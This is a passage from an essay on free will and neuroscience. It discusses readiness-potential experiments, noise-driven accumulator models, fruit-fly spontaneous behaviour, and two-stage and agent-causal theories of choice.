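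We can also calculate the curve for the leaky total. Suppose it has been running for a long time, and we pick out many moments when it is at the threshold. On average, its height above the resting level s seconds earlier is exp(−ks) times its height at the threshold. With k at 0.5, that is 78% half a second before, 61% one second before and 37% two seconds before. After those moments, the average would fall back at the same rate. The experiment counts only the first time the total reaches the threshold, which makes the end of the climb steeper.

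Schurger and colleagues tested this on people who pressed a button with the thumb instead of flexing a wrist. They chose the push, the leak and the threshold to match how long people waited before pressing, usually between five and twenty seconds. The readiness potential they then calculated from the same values matched the recorded one almost exactly from three seconds to 150 milliseconds before the press.

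On this account, the brain commits to moving when the total crosses the threshold, about 150 milliseconds before the press. These participants reported feeling the urge 152 milliseconds before the press, on average. So Libet's gap may exist only because he took the start of an averaged curve for a decision. Crayfish show a similar build-up for a second or two before they start walking. Slow fluctuations, which occur in many kinds of nervous system, explain this more easily than an unconscious plan does.

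### Interrupting people with a click

If the activity drifts all the time, it should sometimes be close to the threshold when a sudden signal comes, and the person should then react unusually fast. Schurger and colleagues tested this by repeating the task with clicks at unpredictable moments, when participants had to press the button as soon as they heard one. The researchers then compared the fastest third of these reactions with the slowest third.

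In the half-second before the click, the average for the fast reactions already showed a larger slow build-up than the average for the slow reactions. People couldn't have been preparing for the click, because they didn't know when it would come. The researchers had asked them to say "coincidence" if a click came just as they were about to move, and left out those trials (about 4%). Fast reactions also didn't come later in the trial than slow ones, so the effect wasn't due to people growing readier as they waited.

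The experiment involved only 13 people, and the researchers claim only that the readiness potential *could* reflect spontaneous activity. In a later study by Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues, *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action* (2018), people waiting for a target could choose to skip ahead in some blocks and skipped when told to in others. The recordings became more alike from trial to trial before chosen skips than before instructed ones. The accumulator model could reproduce this only if its noise shrank before a self-chosen action, so a more orderly process may be at work alongside the random fluctuations.

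### Giving away a thousand dollars

Nobody has a reason to flex a wrist at one moment instead of another, but people do have reasons for most decisions they care about, and for all those they blame each other for. Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019), in *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, therefore compared pointless choices with consequential ones in the same 18 people. Each trial showed the causes of two non-profit organisations, such as one for gun control and one against it. In some blocks, participants chose which organisation should receive $1,000. In others, each organisation would get $500 whichever key they pressed. In both kinds of block, participants were asked to press a key as soon as they had decided.

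| | Pointless choice ($500 each) | Consequential choice ($1,000 to one) |
|---|---|---|
| Average time before pressing | 0.99 seconds | 2.33 seconds |
| Choices that agreed with the person's earlier ratings | 52% | 91% |
| Average slope of the potential in the last second | −1.9 | −0.28 |
| People with a reliable build-up | 14 of 18 | 5 of 18 |

(The readiness potential is a negative voltage, so a more negative slope means a stronger build-up.)

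Maoz and colleagues describe the readiness potential as strikingly absent from the consequential choices, but their first analysis, which found no significant potential, couldn't rule out a small one. When they measured the voltage against a baseline closer to the movement, the data fitted the absence of a potential about three times better than its presence, which is moderate evidence. Five people still showed a build-up.

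If the readiness potential were a general sign that the brain had already decided, it should come before important choices too. The accumulator account gives a good reason for it to fade before those choices. When people care about the outcome, the values of the options drive the total to the threshold, and fluctuations matter much less. The experiment doesn't show that conscious thought produced the important choices, because some other unconscious process might have come first. But it does make it hard to use a result about wrist movements as evidence about decisions involving wills, crimes or job offers.

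The evidence isn't all on one side. Several earlier experiments found a *larger* readiness potential before deliberate actions than before arbitrary ones.

### What people notice, and what they expect to hear

Other researchers had reported that the readiness potential does accompany awareness. When they interrupted people to ask whether they were already preparing to move, they found a build-up only before "yes" answers. Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025), in *Probing for intentions*, suspected that some of these people had been too close to moving to stop.

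In their version, participants pressed the space bar whenever they liked after about three seconds. On some trials a tone sounded first, and they had to hold back the movement and then say whether they had been preparing it. A press within 200 milliseconds of the tone counted as a failure to stop. Among the 20 people analysed, these failures came after a clear build-up, much like the one before an ordinary press. When people did stop, the potential was about the same whether or not they said they had been preparing, and the data favoured no difference by about eleven to one. When the researchers mixed the failures in with the "yes" answers, they again saw the build-up that earlier studies had reported.

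The researchers then simulated several theories. If an unconscious decision starts the build-up and people can report that they are preparing from then on, "yes" answers should have followed a larger potential, but they didn't. A noisy accumulator fitted best when the simulated reports depended on whether the total rose or fell just *after* the tone. This suggests that people may partly work out whether they were preparing after being asked.

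Libet could accept the recordings, though, because he thought the early activity was unconscious and had no reason to expect people to notice it. The simulation counts against his view only if reports of preparing depend on the process behind the potential. When the researchers assigned the answers at random, as if they depended on something else in the brain, none of the theories predicted a difference. One candidate for what the answers depend on is a rhythm over the motor cortex that weakens before movement. It was also weaker before "yes" answers, although one of the two statistical tests of this was inconclusive.

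A second recent experiment shows that the readiness potential isn't only noise. In *The readiness potential reflects detailed prediction of action outcome*, Gärtner, Dercksen and colleagues (2025) had 36 people press a button at their own pace, with at least three seconds between presses. In some blocks a press usually made the same sound, such as a car horn. In others it usually made one of 48 sounds at random, and in the rest it made none. The potential was larger when people knew which sound to expect. When they expected a sound but didn't know which one, it was about the same as when they expected silence.

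The title can mislead, because an observer couldn't tell from the readiness potential which sound was coming. The experiment shows that a person's expectation of a particular result affects the brain activity before the movement. Gärtner and colleagues see this as a challenge to the idea that the potential is accumulated noise. But an electrode on the scalp picks up many processes at once, so random fluctuations could determine when a person presses while expecting the sound adds something to the recording. Their participants also pressed about every 3.3 seconds, close to the minimum interval allowed, which leaves much less room for spontaneous timing than Libet's task did.

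If people do press to produce a specific result, such as a particular sound, the movement belongs to them in a way that a twitch doesn't, even if they have no idea why they pressed at that instant.

### Choosing a balloon

Fong, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the neural trajectories of evidence accumulation and motor preparation processes*, asked whether a free choice builds up in the brain in the same way as a forced one. On free trials, their 49 participants saw a balloon in two colours and chose one of the colours, and on forced trials they saw a single colour and had to take it. In both cases they pressed the same key with the same finger as soon as they had decided, and showed which colour they had chosen afterwards. This kept the choice of colour separate from the choice of which hand to move.

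Free choices took 1.10 seconds on average, and forced choices took 0.86. A signal over the back of the head seems to track the running total in tasks like the moving dots. In free and forced choices alike, this signal rose more steeply before quick decisions than before slow ones, and reached about the same level just before the key press. A signal of preparation over the motor cortex behaved similarly, though less consistently. In the moments before the press, the researchers found no reliable difference between free and forced choices in any signal they measured.

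The ordinary readiness potential at the top of the head didn't show up, although their method of sharpening the recordings may have helped to hide it. Over the part of the motor cortex that controls the right hand, they found only a late build-up, which began at roughly the same time before each press however long the decision had taken. They think it acts as a gate that releases the movement and doesn't itself add up reasons.

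So a free choice may not need a separate process, which may disappoint someone who expected to find the will in one. A compatibilist would expect this result, because on that view a choice is free in virtue of what goes into it. Fong and Feuerriegel make a similar point in a popular article, *Doughnuts and decision making*. Two people can go through the same neural process and choose the same pastry for completely different reasons, and each weighs evidence that comes from her own preferences, goals and experiences.

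It doesn't follow that everything in the process comes from the person. In Scientific American, the same two researchers say that noise partly explains why someone with stable tastes takes the tart on some days and the doughnut on others. Their experiment didn't measure how much of each balloon choice was due to noise. The balloon choice is also an in-between case, since people had some reason to prefer pink to green, but much less reason than they had to prefer one charity to another.

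### Stopping at the last moment

It would be odd if Libet's veto were the only conscious act with nothing unconscious behind it. In *There Is No Free Won't*, Filevich, Kühn and Haggard (2013) looked for brain activity that comes before a decision to hold back. A coloured cue told 13 people to press a key at once, to press after the shortest possible delay, not to press at all, or to choose between pressing at once and delaying. Most instructed trials called for a fast press, and participants could earn money for fast presses, so that delaying would take some effort.

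When people were free to choose, activity in the last 150 milliseconds before the cue was larger on average for fast presses than for delayed ones. Filevich and colleagues conclude that last-moment decisions to hold back, like decisions to act, may depend on unconscious preparation.

One reason for caution is that the task required a short delay, not a veto, since everyone who "inhibited" still pressed the key. Another is that the researchers didn't ask people what they had chosen, but classified the faster half of each person's free presses as rapid and the slower half as delayed. Schurger and colleagues had found that reactions are faster when the activity is already high, even when nobody is choosing anything. Some of the difference may therefore reflect how quickly people pressed rather than what they decided. The instructed trials can't rule this out, because in those a random cue determined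 whether the press should be fast.

Even so, a decision to stop probably has causes in the brain. People can stop in time, within limits. Following earlier work, Gavenas and colleagues took 200 milliseconds before a movement as the point of no return, and in their experiment people failed to hold back on about a quarter of the trials with a tone. Since the reported urge comes between 150 and 200 milliseconds before a movement, this seems to leave almost no time for Libet's veto. However, someone who changes her own mind may be able to stop slightly later, because she doesn't first have to hear or see a signal to stop, as people in such experiments do.

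A veto can be one's own even if it is caused. If a participant stops because a child has put a hand under the button, she is responding to a reason, and that gives her control whatever her brain was doing half a second earlier.

### Whose moment it was

Filevich and colleagues divide a decision to act into what to do, when to do it and whether to do it at all. In Libet's task, the participant settles what to do, and almost settles whether to do it, when she agrees to take part. She knows what the movement will be and intends to make it within the next half-minute or so. She deliberately leaves only the timing open, because the instructions ask her to.

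Even if Schurger and colleagues are right that noise fixes the moment when a participant flexes her wrist, her decision to take part can still express who she is, since she may be curious or want the money. She also controls that decision, since she would have stayed at home if she had a good enough reason. In Shadlen and Roskies's terms, she adopts a policy of moving soon and at no particular time. Similarly, someone who tosses a coin to choose a restaurant has decided to eat out and not to care where.

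The exact moment when a participant pressed expresses very little about her. It may express a few habits, because Schurger's participants tended to press when the dot was in the lower half of the clock, and a long wait on one trial tended to be followed by a long wait on the next. Derk Pereboom could fairly say that nothing about the participant settled that she pressed after 7.4 seconds instead of 7.2. But she had no reason to settle it, and nobody would praise or blame her for it. If basic desert requires her to be the ultimate origin of what she does, her decision to take part also fails that test, for reasons unrelated to noise.

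Libertarians gain little from this case either. The choice of moment is a kind of torn decision, since all the moments are equally good. For such a decision to be free, Mark Balaguer requires that nothing outside the choice influence which of the tied options is chosen. In the accumulator model, fluctuations over the previous second or two carry the total most of the way to the threshold before the person is aware of choosing. Whether or not these fluctuations are due to chance, they look like something that happened to her, not a choice she was making.

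Noise can affect more than the timing of an action. Schurger and colleagues suggest that if someone is a little hungry and a little thirsty, fluctuations may also tip the balance between a muffin and a cup of coffee. And when an opportunity doesn't last, noise in timing can determine whether someone acts at all. For example, a man in a long argument with his brother might keep almost saying something unforgivable, then say it at twenty past nine because of a fluctuation. If his brother had left at a quarter past, the man would never have said it.

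The fluctuation doesn't excuse him, because it mattered only given how close he already was to the threshold. In the model, noise triggers a movement within seconds because the resting level is just below the threshold. If the threshold were twice as high, the same noise would almost never reach it. A man who can calm down or leave the room has some control over how close he gets, and he can fairly be blamed for doing neither. If exhaustion or illness had brought him that close without his knowing, he would have a much better excuse.

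## The turning fly: chance that supplies options

The people in Libet's experiment moved without any outside signal, as he had asked them to. Fruit flies also move without one. Maye, Hsieh and colleagues (2007), in *Order in Spontaneous Behavior*, glued each fly by its head and thorax to a small copper hook and fixed it in the middle of a white, evenly lit drum. The fly could beat its wings but couldn't turn, and an instrument measured the twisting force whenever it tried. Nothing in the drum changed for half an hour, but the flies kept trying to turn left and right, in short bursts like those that turn a free fly by up to 90 degrees in a twentieth of a second.

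### Too patterned for plain noise

If a fly's brain just converts stimuli into movements, with some noise added, then noise triggered the turns, and the gaps between them should look like the output of a random process. The researchers compared the gaps from 13 flies with three such processes.

| Random model of the turns | How the flies differed from it |
|---|---|
| Turns come at random moments, at a constant average rate | The flies had too many long gaps |
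| The average rate itself varies at random | The lengths of the gaps were similar, but in the flies their order mattered |
| A chain of random processes, each setting the rate of the next | Gaps far apart in time were more strongly related in the flies |

To test whether the order of the gaps mattered, they shuffled each list a thousand times. Shuffling made no significant difference to the second model's lists, in which each gap is independent of the ones before. It did make a difference to the flies' lists, so how long a fly waits before turning depends partly on what it did earlier.

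The researchers then used one half of each record to forecast the other. Nonlinear models, in which effects aren't proportional to their causes, forecast better than linear ones. The improvement was slight for the gaps and clearer for the raw record of turning force.

Since nerve cells are nonlinear anyway, this might be true of any brain. To check, Maye and colleagues simulated a simple creature with three nonlinear units. One unit drives the other two, which produce left and right turns and inhibit each other. The mark of a nonlinear process appeared only when they made the units unstable, so that tiny differences grew quickly. They concluded that the fly's circuits are unstable too. But at those settings the simulation no longer behaved like a fly, and when they tuned it to do so, the mark disappeared. The case for instability therefore rests more on ruling out other models than on having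 one that works.

The turning still counts as noise in the sense used so far, because nothing in the fly's surroundings explains it, but unlike plain noise, the sequence has structure. An unstable system can behave like this while following strict rules, as the billiard table does. Maye and colleagues call the behaviour indeterministic, meaning that nobody could predict it exactly, and they stress that the processes behind it may be deterministic. *Information Driven Self-Organization of Complex Robotic Behaviors* describes robots with entirely deterministic controllers whose behaviour still varies in ways an observer can't decipher. So the flies provide no evidence of chance, although a university press release, *Methods Developed for Ocean Data Applied to Study of Fruit Flies* (Aguilera, 2007), reported that free will could exist, at least in fruit flies.

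### Why animals vary what they do

Björn Brembs, one of the researchers on the fly study, thinks animals evolved to vary their behaviour because predators exploit predictable prey. *Towards a scientific concept of free will as a biological trait* (Brembs, 2010) gives several examples. Many fish respond to a sudden change of pressure by bending away from it and darting off. The tentacled snake disturbs the water with the rear part of its body so that the fish dart into its mouth. A bird called the painted redstart startles camouflaged flies into jumping and then catches them against the bright sky. Cockroaches, by contrast, run from a puff of air at an angle that varies so much that a predator can't anticipate it.

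Variation also helps animals search. Reynolds and Frye (2007), in *Free-Flight Odor Tracking in Drosophila*, tracked freely flying flies and found that the distances between sharp turns had no typical length. The flies mixed many short flights with a few very long ones, which is an efficient way to look for scarce, scattered food.

A brain can also learn to vary less. When researchers heated a tethered fly each time it began to turn left, it learned to stop turning left. Brembs takes this as evidence that variability is a trait under the brain's control, which animals reduce when a reliable solution is available. Variability is unlikely to be just a defect that evolution hasn't managed to remove, because it helps animals escape and find food.

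Martin Heisenberg, a neurobiologist who studied flies for decades, drew a similar lesson in a 2009 *Nature* essay quoted by Information Philosopher. The bacterium *E. coli* swims forward, then tumbles at random and swims in a new direction. Its sensors affect how it alternates between the two, so the random tumbling helps it find food. Heisenberg thought animals' brains do something similar with possible actions, which they "continuously preactivate, discard and reconfigure" while evaluating their likely consequences.

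The ability to behave differently in the same situation is useful, but it isn't obviously free will. Brembs (2013), in *All brains possess free will because there is no design in biology*, defines free will as this ability and calls it "the mental coin toss". On that definition, free will is a matter of degree, and flies have some. But Brembs accepts that moral responsibility requires more, because nobody would blame a person for harm caused by convulsions during a seizure. Etienne Vermeersch, a philosopher who answered Heisenberg in *Nature*, imagined three schoolgirls whose teacher tells them to believe Pythagoras's theorem. One accepts it without question, one checks the proof first, and the third refuses, perhaps because of a quantum event in her brain. The girl who checks the proof seems the most free, even though the third is the least predictable.

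### Chance proposes and judgement selects

In Vermeersch's example, the idea of checking the proof might have occurred to the girl by chance, and she would still have judged the proof for herself. Two-stage theories of free will generalise this. Chance affects which options or considerations come to mind, and the person's judgement then selects among them.

Brembs traces the idea to William James. In a lecture published in 1884, James said that it was a matter of chance which of two streets he would take home. He imagined the powers governing the universe wiping out ten minutes and setting him back at the door, where he chose the other street. This example anticipated van Inwagen's replays by about a century, and it puts the chance in the choice itself. But James had come much closer to a two-stage theory when he compared new ideas to Darwin's chance variations, with an unstable brain producing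 the ideas and the world then confirming or refuting them.

Daniel Dennett worked out a version in his 1978 essay "On Giving Libertarians What They Say They Want." When someone faces an important decision, a partly undetermined process in the mind produces a series of considerations. The person rejects some as irrelevant, and the rest enter her reasoning and explain her decision. Dennett didn't think free will needed indeterminism. He thought indeterminism would do no harm at this stage, but that a fixed procedure like the ones computers use to produce random-looking numbers would work as well. Alfred Mele, who is undecided between compatibilism and libertarianism, described a similar "modest" libertarianism in 1995.

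Suppose Nora will accept job B unless she remembers that job A is near her sister, in which case she will choose A. Each minute she thinks, there is a one-in-ten chance that she remembers this. If she thinks for ten minutes, the chance that she never remembers it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If we replayed those ten minutes many times, she would choose A in about 65% of the replays and B in the rest.

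Her future is open, but in every replay she chooses the job that seems better to her, given what she has thought of. This avoids Smart's worry about leaping up to eat a slug, because she would have to judge the idea a good one before acting on it. It also explains why she chose A instead of B in a particular replay: she remembered her sister. Hobart's objection is weaker here, since the act still comes from her character.

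However, Nora's future becomes less open as she thinks more carefully. If she takes half an hour, the chance that she never remembers her sister falls to about 4%. In this example, her future is open to the extent that she might overlook something important, and it's hard to see why anyone should want that for its own sake. Chance is more valuable when she has to invent an option, such as asking to do job A part-time. She might never find it by going through the obvious ones in order. But Dennett's fixed procedure could also produce it unexpectedly, and she would benefit just as much.

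### Neither the options nor the standards

The main objection is that Nora controls neither of the things that produce her decision. She didn't choose which thoughts occurred to her, and once they had, her standards settled what she would do. Galen Strawson's regress applies to those standards, and a random supply of options does not stop it.

Mele replies that the agent loses no control when chance affects which options occur to her. Even in a determined world, we don't control which of our memories come to mind at a given moment, and few compatibilists think this makes us unfree. This is a good defence against the objection that chance takes control away, but it doesn't show that chance adds any.

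People also have some influence over what occurs to them. Potter points out that the ideas a person has in a new situation depend on what she has learned and on her habits of thought, so the randomness works within limits she has helped to set. These limits can change when our usual ideas aren't working. A region of the brainstem then releases the chemical norepinephrine across the cortex, which disrupts the patterns that networks of neurons had settled into and lets less familiar ideas emerge. On his view, a person can decide to draw on this randomness, as Nora can by going for a walk or asking herself what she has missed.

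We also credit people for their choices in other cases where they don't control the options. A photographer might take two hundred pictures of a crowd and publish one. She had no control over anyone's expression, but the published picture is her work, and her choice of it shows what she finds interesting. She is responsible for the selection partly because she could have thrown all the pictures away and gone back the next day. Nora can likewise decide that none of her thoughts so far is good enough and keep thinking.

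Earlier events shaped the photographer's taste too, so the comparison supports the claim that a decision partly due to chance can express a person and be under their control, but not that the person is its ultimate origin. Brembs's comparison of decisions with evolution has the same limitation. Mutation and natural selection together can produce a wing that neither would have produced alone, but nobody concludes that birds are responsible for having wings. Unlike natural selection, Nora has a view about what would be good, and she can revise it when someone gives her a reason. That ability matters a great deal for control, whether or not any of her thoughts arrived by chance.

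### Where the control comes from

Kevin Mitchell's *Free Agents* (2023) also begins with simple organisms but gives chance a different role. Big Biology's *Nothing in biology makes sense except through time* (2023) summarises his view as the claim that humans have free will because all organisms have agency. *Naturalising Agent Causation* (Potter and Mitchell, 2022) argues that whole organisms, and not only their parts, can cause things.

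Potter and colleagues think physics leaves multiple futures open to an organism. It dies in most of them, so it has to do work to bring about one in which it survives. So when they ask about control, they are asking how an organism prevents all the things it doesn't want from happening.

They answer that a system's organisation limits what its parts can do. The electrons in a computer obey the laws of physics, but the hardware and the program limit where they can go. Similarly, a brain's structure limits what its noisy parts can do, and natural selection has favoured structures that make useful actions likely. The smallest details don't fully determine what happens, and this "causal slack", as Potter calls it, leaves room for the organisation of the whole to make a difference.

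This means Nora's reasons don't arrive with fixed weights. In a chapter he wrote with Mitchell, Potter argues that she has to work out how much the pay matters compared with the people while she deliberates, and that the weights she arrives at explain her choice. Unlike many libertarians, he accepts that once her thinking has settled on B, she can't choose A at that instant, because her brain can't jump from one state to another against all her reasoning. She can only hold off, think again and gradually change her mind. *The Disutility of Indeterminism* asks why anyone would want the power to act against their own deliberation, and Potter agrees that nobody should.

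### Whether the luck has gone

If we replayed Nora's decision from when she starts thinking, rather than from the last instant, she would sometimes give more weight to the pay and accept A, and sometimes give more weight to the people and accept B. Potter concedes that nothing about her beforehand explains why she weighted them one way instead of the other. He thinks her deliberation explains it, and that she controls her deliberation, though not perfectly.

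The luck objection still applies at the point where the deliberations diverge, as it does in Jane's choice between Hawaii and Colorado, but it now concerns many small events during Nora's thinking instead of one large event at the end. This is an improvement when her reasons clearly favour one job. If a stray fluctuation briefly makes the worse job look attractive, she has time to notice her mistake, just as a long run of evidence reduces the effect of noise in the accumulator model. When the jobs are nearly equal, there may be no mistake to notice, and a small early fluctuation may lead her to dwell on the pay, find more to say for it and end up sincerely valuing it more. Her final weights are hers in the sense of expression, but she didn't settle that she would have those weights and not the others.

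Potter might object that the replays assume fixed odds for each outcome. He denies that such odds exist, because people can do endlessly many things in endlessly many new situations, and no brain could store a probability for each in advance. That seems right about brains, but a die doesn't store probabilities either, and we can still ask how likely it is to land on six.

Goff, in *Does Quantum Mechanics allow for Free Will?*, raises a related problem for Mitchell. Suppose the quantum rule for calculating probabilities implies a 90% chance that Goff's particles will end up where they would be if he watered his dragon tree. Goff thinks that if being determined to water it would make the choice not really up to him, then having its probability fixed by physics is no less constraining. Mitchell can answer that the organisation of Goff's brain helps make the probability 90%. This is a good answer,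 but a determinist could say the same about a probability of 100%.

It also raises a difficulty for the idea of causal slack. A complete physical description of Nora's brain includes how its parts are arranged. If that description leaves two outcomes open, then her brain's organisation at that moment leaves them open too, and something else settles which one occurs. Organisation can still narrow the range of what Nora might do, and can narrow it again a moment later.

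Mitchell argues against Sapolsky that if our beliefs and desires completely determined what we do, we would have "so much control that we end up with no choice". A compatibilist needn't see this as a loss. Nora thought about it because she wanted the considerations to determine which job she took, and the more completely they did, the better her thinking worked.
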